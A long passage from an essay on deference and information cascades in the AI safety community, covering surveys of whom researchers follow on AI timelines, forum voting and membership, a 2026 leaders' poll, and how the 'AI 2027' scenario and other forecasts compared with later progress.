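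Lewis acknowledges that if everyone were modest and did nothing else, there would be no new evidence to defer to. He admires how the economist Scott Sumner handles this. Sumner develops his own models as independently as he can, because that is how the profession learns, but says that if he were dictator he should carry out the policy most economists favour.

A comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes, from the inside, a group in which most people deferred. In about 2018, the commenter heard more than a dozen people say AI would very soon reach a certain level of capability. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so the people who repeated it did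 well to trust their friends. But almost nobody could explain the reasoning behind it, so they would have been just as confident if Hassabis had been wrong.

A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post was more relaxed about deference, as long as people defer only to those of higher status. The commenter argued that opinions then rarely travel in loops, so people double-count less evidence and cascades are less likely. This is partly right, because leaders who never treat their followers' agreement as evidence can't mistake their own view, repeated back to them, for confirmation.

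But cascades and double-counting can happen without loops. When Ann, Bob and Carol chose in turn, information travelled only one way. If ten deputies adopt a leader's view, a newcomer who takes them for independent assessors will count the leader's opinion ten times, even though nobody has deferred to anyone of lower status.

Strictly upward deference also keeps the juniors' evidence from reaching the leader. Everyone then depends on what happens to a few people, as with the "royal family", whose bad luck could put a whole society off a good technique. Much therefore depends on whether the commenter's conditions hold, namely that people at the top try not to conform and that capable people can gain status fairly easily. Benson-Tilsen warns that deference does more harm when people choose whom to follow by looking at who already has followers. High status is then a sign of past deference as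 much as of knowledge.

The same commenter suggested that deferring does little harm if nobody defers to you. That may be true of private beliefs, but surveys and open letters count every participant, including those nobody defers to.

### Choosing whom to follow

A person's past predictions might be a better guide than their status to how much others should defer to them. In 2022 Yudkowsky alarmed many readers by writing that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that the best people could hope for was to "die with dignity". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a lot of time on the subject.

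Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement creating an AI that would improve itself and transform the world with little computing power. AI progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these cases and that a full list would make Yudkowsky look better.

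After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that his main claim needed more support. He had listed Yudkowsky's mistakes without weighing them against the fact that Yudkowsky had seen the problem before almost anyone else. But he still thought being first with an idea doesn't make someone a reliable judge of it. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some may be early because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

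Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought that Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, while people who never make bold claims leave no embarrassing record. Garfinkel's method also penalises people who publish their independent impressions, because those who publish all-things-considered views, which draw on other people's judgments, will have better records. Followers would then defer to people who had themselves deferred. In his own post, Ngo proposes judging people by how good their advice would have been, which depends more on whether their predictions were original and roughly right than on whether they were precise. He admits that the quality of advice is harder to measure.

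Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that precise probabilities matter a great deal to people with decisions to make. For example, a funder who wants to prevent human extinction might be choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, preventing a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it matters in one future in two, so pandemic work is 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo would have the funder give each adviser's outlook a share of the budget, so that the whole budget doesn't depend on a single number. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but pointed out that the shares still matter, since cutting an adviser's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money.

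Both sides have a point because they are discussing different uses of an expert. The predictions of 1999 and 2001 resemble the one from 2022 closely enough to count against Yudkowsky's probabilities. They are much weaker evidence about whether his arguments are worth reading, and Garfinkel himself recommended reading them. A newcomer could therefore reasonably take questions and ideas from original thinkers and probabilities from people with good forecasting records. Similar records for other leading figures would help, since ten failed predictions are little reason to distrust someone's forecasts if everyone who has written as much has made as many.

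People who don't have time to study a subject can still assess the expert they follow. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen suggests that people say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as visible errors in the person's argument or a history of plausible claims that turned out to be false. Lewis describes a bet, which he credits to Pablo Stafforini, for testing someone who claims to have found something the experts missed. A believer and a sceptic hire an expert to read the new argument. If the expert moves significantly towards the believer's view, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the believer does.

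### Two numbers and a source

The usual proposal for getting the benefits of deference without the harm is to keep two estimates, an independent impression to share with others and an all-things-considered view to act on. Lewis thinks the first is usually more helpful to publish, because others can combine it with their own. If people publish the second instead, others may count the same opinion twice, as Aaron did when he asked Max about the rain.

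Clarke's proposal that people say whom they defer to adds a third piece of information. If someone says "I expect this by 2030, mainly because Alice does", listeners can check whether Alice still believes it and can take their objections to her. Benson-Tilsen recommends this under the heading "Take me to your leader". In some communities, people in a debate are expected to defend what they say or change their minds, which tempts those who have deferred to invent arguments they never relied on. He would rather they named the person they trust, and that listeners treated this as a respectable answer. A drawback is that the leader may never have asked for followers and may not want to debate on their behalf.

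Separating a forecaster's own view from one that takes full account of other people's is hard. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in an essay that forecasts of transformative AI should cover a wide range of dates because experts disagree so much. A forecaster who replied gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The forecaster usually states figures fairly close to a non-deferring view, to avoid "deference cascades", but found the two views hard to separate because the non-deferring one came from talking to many people. Taking full account of others would give a somewhat later median and a wider range, with more weight on very early dates too. The difference was small, but readers would not have known about it from the figures alone. A blend of the two is also the hardest kind of number to interpret, because it represents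 neither the forecaster's own view nor their overall belief.

Keeping both numbers is also psychologically hard, because someone who does so may spend years on an approach they think will probably fail. Lewis suspects that many people can't do this, and that those who make great discoveries may have to be overconfident. If so, keeping both numbers might be a better habit for people who weigh evidence than for people who look for it.

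Why should anyone bother with the first number if the second is more accurate? In March 2026 a writer on LessWrong described getting stuck on this question. Other forecasters had spent thousands more hours thinking about AI timelines, so the writer had considered, half jokingly, assigning one of them to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever came up. Even someone very modest about their own judgment should reject the die. If six forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error only about 40% as large as that of one picked at random.

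One writer rejected deferring to others on AI timelines for several reasons. People who understand why forecasters disagree can update when new evidence arrives, and useful research requires a model of how AI is developing as well as a date. Surveys and prediction markets are only as reliable as their participants are independent. The writer concluded that reasoning about whom to trust had become a way of never studying the subject, and that learning enough to form a view would take less time than feared. People who haven't yet learned enough have no independent impression to report. Clarke suggests they can say that they have no independent view and don't know whom to defer to.

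## Whom AI safety researchers defer to

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, used a survey to act on the proposal that people say whom they follow. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The answers are now dated, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and most of today's full-time AI safety staff joined the field after that. But the survey is unusually direct evidence, because most claims about deference in the field rest on personal impressions.

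### The names people gave

Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra or themselves, the latter meaning that they relied mainly on their own independent impression. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Next were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each of these four came up roughly twice as often, or more, as anyone further down the list.

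Clarke also tried giving three points to each respondent's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. The order changed slightly, but the same people ranked highest.

Counting names can make a community's sources look more varied than they are. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions and arguments, so Clarke grouped them with Cotra's report in what he called the Open Philanthropy cluster. Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, formed another cluster, and Kokotajlo was in one of his own. One mistaken assumption could have misled Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano alike, even though a respondent who named them might seem to have consulted three separate authorities. Clarke used his judgment to draw the clusters, and someone else could have drawn them differently.

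Clarke had suspected that the community's knowledge of timelines came from about ten people, but the results only partly fit this. Clarke was surprised by how many different people respondents named and how many respondents relied on themselves, but a handful of people still got most of the attention.

Informed people also disagreed about whom to trust. Respondents gave little weight to the forecasting site Metaculus or to large surveys of AI researchers. Clarke approved, arguing that many answers in those surveys look inconsistent and that AI experts spend little time practising forecasting. But a commenter pointed out that Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had put more weight on Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, and less on Cotra.

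### What the answers leave out

Anyone who saw the forum post advertising the survey could answer it. People who enjoy thinking about where their beliefs come from were probably more likely to respond, and they may defer less than others. Clarke also suspected that people with independent views were keener to respond because it is "cool" to have such views.

One commenter noted that even when answering anonymously, people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested reading the results as showing whom people *claim* to defer to. Another reader thought they had probably answered "inside view", the forum's usual term for an independent impression. Looking back, they said they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to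 seven years had influenced them, though they would have given both less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

That reader saw two numbers without the uncertainty around them. Forecasters' ranges can be very wide. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's central 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

Deference can also be indirect. If 30 out of 100 respondents name Cotra and another 20 name a less famous colleague who took the forecast from her, the tally gives her 30%, but half the group depends on her. Clarke suspected that some of the less prominent people in the results followed one of the leading clusters, which would mean there was more deference than the survey showed.

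The survey may also have overcounted deference, since someone who had checked Cotra's reasoning and agreed with it might still have named her. It didn't define how much checking makes a view independent, so two people who had each spent an hour on her report could have answered differently. It also didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each name. One might have adopted Cotra's date outright, while another moved their own estimate by a year.

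The names would probably be different now. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which suggests where attention has moved, is one person's collection of 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, including publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Anthropic has more connections than any other organisation in the most recent period, but it accounts for only 9 of the 82 events since the start of 2024 that did not involve money. The collection also lists 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any earlier year. The author warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. They also measure who was active, which is a poor guide to whose opinions others adopted.

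### A close community that disagrees

Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the field from the outside. In 2024 Ahmed and several co-authors published a paper in *First Monday* on the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning its shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined how the community maintains that culture through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records Ahmed's description of a community with its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims".

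A newcomer to such a community learns the technical subject, but also which texts to read and whose judgment to respect. Ahmed's opening example is an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a company. The student never decides to defer to anyone, but each step makes some arguments familiar and leaves others out.

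Belonging to the community is weaker evidence of deference than it may seem. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about meeting people in clothing with effective altruist logos who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Counting everyone with such ties as a follower would overestimate the number of followers.

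Ahmed also told Hendrix that the community had no culture of disclosure. According to Ahmed, people on its forums sometimes suggested not mentioning that a project was connected to effective altruism. If that is common, outsiders can undercount shared influences too, because two apparently unrelated experts may have the same funder and reading list. Ahmed is a critic of the field who thinks it takes attention from present harms. The study describes how the community works, which can explain how opinions might spread but doesn't show how many people took theirs from someone else.

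*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked about the first human-level AI, how a catastrophe might happen, and what the field had got wrong. The experts disagreed about basic questions more than McLean had expected, and more than an outsider might infer.

| Claim | Experts who broadly agreed | Experts who disagreed |
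|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI is a likely route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every conversation. The experts who said nothing about a claim may have agreed, disagreed or had no opinion.

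More than half of the interviewees also criticised arguments that helped to found the field, which suggests that they do not defer to Yudkowsky and Bostrom on everything. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract theory, especially in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. Hubinger defended the older work, saying that when MIRI did it, there were no highly capable general models to run experiments on.

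Part of this disagreement comes from how McLean chose and questioned the interviewees. McLean sought a diversity of opinion, so a wide spread of views is less surprising than it would be in a random sample. McLean also asked people to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. Their answers are therefore closer to independent impressions than to all-things-considered views, and people whose impressions differ may still act on much the same beliefs. The sample had gaps too, since none of the several people McLean approached at MIRI was available and everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

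The interviewees included Cotra, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, whose opinions others in the field follow. Disagreement among such leading voices is good evidence that they have not simply copied one another, but weak evidence about whether the hundreds of less prominent researchers who read them have copied them.

When McLean asked about the movement's mistakes, four of the interviewees said they thought many people in the field did not think enough for themselves and adopted the views of a small elite. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, worried about "hero worship". Ole Jorgensen, another interviewee, said that "there's probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring." If Jorgensen is right, surveys that ask people to report their own deference will miss much of it.

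The interviewees named Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom as examples of the elite. Yudkowsky and Christiano were also among the leading names in the 2022 survey, but Bostrom was not, perhaps because the survey covered only timelines. Researchers can defer to different people on different questions, such as Cotra on timelines and Bostrom on what a dangerous AI looks like, so the survey is a poor guide to whom they would follow on whether alignment is solved.

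### Votes and visibility

Researchers also learn what their colleagues think from the forums where they post. Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum vote on posts and comments, and the vote totals, called karma, affect what other readers see. On LessWrong, users with more karma also have stronger votes. If established members are good judges, this gives newcomers a better reading list. It also means a post's score partly reflects what established members already think.

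Early votes can change later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this in a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site, which MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes as similar to Reddit. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments an artificial vote up or down as soon as they appeared, so the votes were unrelated to quality. They then compared these comments with ones they had left alone.

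An artificial vote up made the next reader 32% more likely to vote a comment up. If ten readers in a hundred would normally have done so, about thirteen would after seeing the artificial vote. The effect accumulated, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Artificial votes down had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on its starting point.

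This herding has different causes from a cascade, although it resembles the way a cascade depends on the luck of the first few choices. Muchnik and colleagues attribute it to a mixture of changed opinions, a general habit of voting up, and higher turnout, since people were more likely to vote on a comment that already had an artificial vote. Some of the extra approval therefore came from readers who liked the comment anyway but would not otherwise have voted, so a high score can make support look stronger without anybody having changed their mind.

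*Meta*, a LessWrong user's post about the karma system, drew the site's attention to the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. The user had once opposed comment scores altogether but had come to think that LessWrong used them well. The size of the effect on LessWrong is unknown. In the experiment, it varied by topic and by whether readers were looking at comments by friends or enemies, and short comments on news stories are very different from long technical posts. Experienced readers of alignment research might be better at resisting the influence of a stray vote, but they also know one another, and a vote on LessWrong may come from people whose judgment they respect.

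Visibility might matter less if popular posts attracted more checking. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) found that in the most visible online threads about agentic AI (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), requests for evidence tended to come late or not at all. The strength of this pattern varied between communities with different norms. The study is observational, so visibility may not have caused the delay; exciting claims might attract both attention and quick, casual replies. It also did not cover AI safety forums, where critics often reply to popular posts at length. Even there, readers who see a post in its first few hours may see a high score before they see any criticism.

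### Who can speak on the Alignment Forum

Only members can post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum, and everything they write there also appears on LessWrong. According to the Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, other people's work reaches the Forum only if a member promotes it from LessWrong or a moderator approves it. In the meantime, it is public on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it.

Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. Transformer quotes the site's advice to produce "lots of great AI alignment content" and post it to LessWrong. One administrator described three usual routes: writing good comments that members promote, attending an event whose participants the organisers want as members, or having a name the administrator recognised for alignment work they thought was good.

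A researcher who had summarised seventy interpretability papers with a colleague criticised the Forum's membership process in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The pair's post had appeared on the Forum, but the researcher could not reply to comments there after failing to get membership through a "long and opaque process". The Forum's team answered that they openly told people almost any application was very unlikely to be accepted, and that they responded quickly to people who used the site's contact button.

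This arrangement gives readers with little time a discussion among people who know the subject, and they can still read the wider debate on LessWrong. But it can make a post look less contested on the Forum than it is. Suppose five members and fifteen non-members comment on a post, and one member and nine non-members object to it. If nobody promotes the non-members' comments, Forum readers see one objection among five comments, while LessWrong readers see ten among twenty.

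Moderators can narrow the range of opinion among members without rejecting anyone for their views, if they judge quality by standards that existing members share. Nothing in the dispute over the seventy summaries suggests that the author's views were the obstacle. Testing whether membership narrows opinion would require comparing accepted applicants with refused ones, or the comments members promote with those they don't.

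### A poll of leaders

Meetings raise similar problems. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed expected attendees. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They agreed more about priorities, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go to reducing the risk that people use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state.

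When the organisers published the results, a commenter objected that they had helped create this agreement. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a certain outlook, and had then given them a reading list. The list included widely read memos by prominent members of the community, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled power grabs. The organisers then polled the attendees and reported that leaders and key thinkers agreed. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

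The organiser who ran the survey accepted parts of this. Some of the talks and most popular memos did emphasise the danger, and some people had answered after reading them. But the organiser thought it likely that many had answered before they looked at the memos and before the full agenda was out, though the complete data were not available to confirm this. The organisers had highlighted a few memos at the start, but soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks of AI that does what its operators want got many votes, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer. The organiser also said that disagreements in the field about how to spend money and effort had partly prompted the survey, so many attendees would have thought about the question beforehand.

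The votes are a weaker defence than the timing. The experiment on comments showed that a vote total partly reflects how earlier voters voted, and attendees who had just read a persuasive memo might well vote for it. Some highlighted memos did badly, so being on the reading list was not enough to win people over. The organisers could learn more by comparing answers submitted before the memos were available with those submitted afterwards. If about three quarters of the early group already wanted more work on power grabs, the memos cannot have had much influence on the result.

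The wording of the survey may have produced some apparent findings. Respondents leaned slightly against putting more resources into preventing takeover by a misaligned AI, which surprised the organisers. The critic pointed out that the organisers had asked whether to direct more or less effort to each danger "on the current margin". Respondents who imagined a fixed budget had to choose something to cut, while those who imagined a growing one could vote to increase everything. The result also came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032, so an average for "leaders" combined two groups that disagreed.

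Another commenter thought that averaging views across so large a gathering was a poor way to measure what leaders think, because each school of thought has only a few real leaders. They suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the majority view from each school. They named five schools whose outlook differed from that of most attendees, including MIRI's, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented.

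Whom researchers defer to matters because different groups make different forecasts. Half of the summit's respondents gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for when AI would have an even chance of being able to automate over 90% of jobs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, half of the answers about full automation fell between around 2045 and some time after 2120, according to one commenter's reading of the chart. The dates are not directly comparable, because the questions differed and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys. But half of the summit's answers fell within five years, while half of the researchers' answers spanned more than seventy-five. Deference to the same few forecasters could explain the summit's narrow range, but so could selection, since people who think such AI is a century away rarely become AI safety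 leaders.

### Following beliefs over time

Clarke, McLean and the summit's organisers each questioned a group of people once, recording what they said they believed or whom they said they followed. Ahmed described the setting in which such beliefs spread. The vote experiment measured influence directly, but among users of a general news site. How far a few leading voices shaped the opinions of the whole field is therefore still a matter of impression, even among people who know the field well.

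To measure deference, researchers could ask the same people every few months for their independent impressions, their all-things-considered views, and what they had read since the last survey. When a leading voice announced a new forecast, the researchers could check whether people who had heard only the number changed their views as much as people who had studied the reasons. New AI models often change the minds of leaders and everyone else at once, so the most useful cases would be those in which a leading voice changed position in a month with no major model release.

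## Three beliefs in AI safety traced to their sources

Nobody seems to have run such a study, so the best evidence of how a belief spread is usually its history. There is enough written evidence to trace three beliefs: that AI safety needed technical research more than public persuasion, that human-level AI will come soon, and that researchers should try to understand the internal workings of AI models. Much of this evidence is people explaining their own past choices, and people are sometimes wrong about why they believed something.

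### Technical research before public persuasion

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, made it one of its main subjects in the 2010s, and Benson-Tilsen was among those who worked on it. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he describes how he would have justified this focus in 2016. Decision theory would show what kinds of agent are possible and help explain which of them have *reflective stability*, meaning roughly that they would not choose to replace their own way of deciding. Researchers could then map the possible designs for an AI and work out how to set its values.

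He now wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that the subject seemed interesting and that he knew mathematics. He still thinks the longer justification he gave was true and useful, but it was not what had led him to choose the subject. Anyone who heard only that justification would have counted him as one more person who had independently concluded that decision theory mattered.

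Yudkowsky's preference for technical work fits his expectation in 2001 that his own small team would build the first AI to surpass humans, since a group with that plan needs a correct theory more than public support. Wei Dai, replying to Benson-Tilsen, called the plan an attempt at "technological victory". Dai thought Yudkowsky should have worried more that others would be inspired to try the same thing, and doubted that a small team could win the race while also taking care over safety.

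Benson-Tilsen uses "social victory" to mean convincing everyone not to build AGI, and he describes the field's neglect of it as a "founder effect". In biology, a founder effect occurs when a new population inherits the peculiarities of the few individuals who started it. Benson-Tilsen presents his claim as an impression and gives no figures.

Few people at the time had independent evidence about which kind of work would do more good. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, mentions small pilot projects to see what worked in outreach, strategy research and technical research. So MIRI had given outreach some attention, but small pilots could not show whether a large campaign would change governments' minds. Holden Karnofsky, from outside MIRI, also questioned the technical priority, asking Muehlhauser whether the kind of mathematics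 Paul Christiano was developing after one of MIRI's workshops was likely to have a direct impact.

Deference is not the only possible explanation for the priority. Benson-Tilsen's own answer mentions interest and mathematical skill, which would have drawn mathematicians to MIRI, and people with a talent for politics elsewhere, even if nobody had deferred about strategy. Dai wondered whether people had missed Yudkowsky's mistakes because they admired him or because he wrote confidently, or whether he had been right given what people knew then. Another reader took Dai to mean that people had deferred to the wrong person, which is a different fault from deferring too much.

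There was also a respectable argument against public persuasion. One commenter suggested that a main effect of Yudkowsky's warnings was to draw talented young people into AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who could have predicted that in 2006 or 2010. The commenter pointed to an episode in 2010, when Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction to a disturbing thought experiment on LessWrong about a future AI helped make it famous. Someone who expected warnings to backfire had a reason other than deference to prefer quiet technical work. Nobody in the exchange says that MIRI's researchers reasoned this way, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that Yudkowsky, by creating the community around LessWrong, did more than anyone else to improve the chances of social victory.

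Yudkowsky himself later turned towards persuasion. In a 2022 post, he wrote that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel observed in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that the post contained no substantial arguments, and he took its impact as a sign of how much people deferred to Yudkowsky. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If the field had still been taking its priorities from Yudkowsky, it should have turned towards persuasion too, but more than half of its full-time staff did technical work in 2025. This is only weak evidence that the field had stopped following him, because most of these staff had arrived after MIRI's decision-theory years and many worked for companies that pay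 for technical results.

Deference probably explains how Benson-Tilsen came to decision theory, since he says so himself, though he is one person recalling a choice nine years later. A cascade in the strict sense fits less well, because people in a cascade set aside evidence of their own, and a student who had just discovered AI risk had hardly any evidence about whether research or persuasion would do more good. He was more like Bob when he copies Ann because checking isn't worth the time and money. If putting research first was a mistake, the mistake could also last, because few people tried persuasion and so there were few results that might have changed anyone's mind. Bala and Goyal's imaginary society gave up a good technique for ever for the same reason.

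### From Cotra's report to "AI 2027"

Beliefs about AI timelines are harder to trace, because each new generation of models can change everybody's mind at once. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used biology as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Her low estimate was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Her high estimate was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, around 10¹⁷ times as much. She then estimated when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make each amount affordable. Weighing these possibilities, she estimated a roughly even chance of transformative AI by 2050.

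Carlsmith joined the team that produced such reports in 2019 and later led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that the team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the reasoning without trusting Open Philanthropy's staff, and then either agree or say where it went wrong. The team knew that most readers would never do this, but thought it important that they could. Carlsmith is describing his own team's ideals, but critics did challenge the reports. Yudkowsky told Cotra that her premises were clearly false and that, if he had to name a direction, her dates were too late. Others have since suspected that social pressure at Open Philanthropy pushed her forecast later, though one of them admits that this is very hard to disprove.

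Cotra showed her reasoning so that people could check it instead of taking her word for it, but published reasoning also reassures people who don't check it. By October 2022, respondents to Clarke's survey were deferring to her more than to anyone else.

The most-followed forecast in 2022 therefore did not predict a short timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline was much shorter, and in 2021 he had published *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast of the next few years. According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, short timelines swept the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

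In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI fully automates programming and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. It became one of the field's best-known pieces of public writing. The year in the title had been Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One of the five later explained that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that they had all thought 2027 plausible and close to the most likely single year. The team's website said that the scenario was not a confident prediction.

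The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 16% chance, 2028 14%, 2029 12% and 2030 9%, with the chances shrinking slowly after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2030. A reader who remembers the title and repeats 2027 as the experts' forecast gives a date three years before the median without noticing, and the next person hears only that date.

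Yudkowsky thought the title traded credibility for attention, but he didn't tell the authors because he expected it to make no difference. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed it if he had told them, since they had interviewed him early on and wanted his advice. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been an error. Others defended the title as a warning of dangers that might come soon. In the models, the evidence that gets lost is usually the followers', but here a leading voice kept a criticism to himself.

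In November 2025, when he wrote *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen thought that most of the resources for reducing existential risk were being allocated on the presumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive within a decade. He called this consensus somewhat overconfident and also "somewhat unreal", since he suspected that many people believed it mainly because everyone else seemed to. In his view, critics had no particular person's reasons to answer and were left attacking "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

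He did not count how many people this described. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant said that people hold most beliefs they can't easily check in much the same way, and that this often works reasonably well. A reply that appears to be Benson-Tilsen's objected that timelines affect unusually many decisions, and that a consensus in such an uncertain field is less likely to be right. The reply's writer recalled discussing research on enhancing human intelligence with more than five funders, all of whom dismissed it because timelines were short. This shows that the belief in short timelines affected funding decisions, but not where each funder got that belief.

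People can also plan for short timelines without believing in them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a Google DeepMind research team says it particularly values work that pays off within two to five years. The team is unsure when AGI will arrive, but thinks the scenarios in which it arrives that soon are the most important to influence. An outsider who looked only at how such researchers spend their time could mistake their shared priorities for agreement about timelines.

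### How the forecasts fared

Within a year, part of the consensus could be checked against events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. The table gives some of the forecasts Todd discusses.

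| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
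| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | "AI 2027": $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company leaders' hype. He says he reasoned from four sources of progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time, and software that lets models act as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often settled about halfway between that trend and the older one, which is partly why his numbers were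 too low.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own forecasts, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on their numerical forecasts was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July 2026 update raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had forecast. But the best score on a test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, below their forecast of 85%. The overall figure depends on the method, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

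They also report an error in a graph they had shared with the original scenario. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. Anyone who had based their forecast on the graph had therefore included the error.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its dates move later. The scenario has programming fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves that date to December 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75% of the pace, the dates are August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so in February 2026 they put the whole period between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Todd estimates the pace at 70–90% and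 counts "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts.

None of this shows when AI will transform the world, because the forecasts were about test scores and revenue. As Todd and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. But people who believed in short timelines were more accurate about the speed of progress than people who dismissed such timelines.

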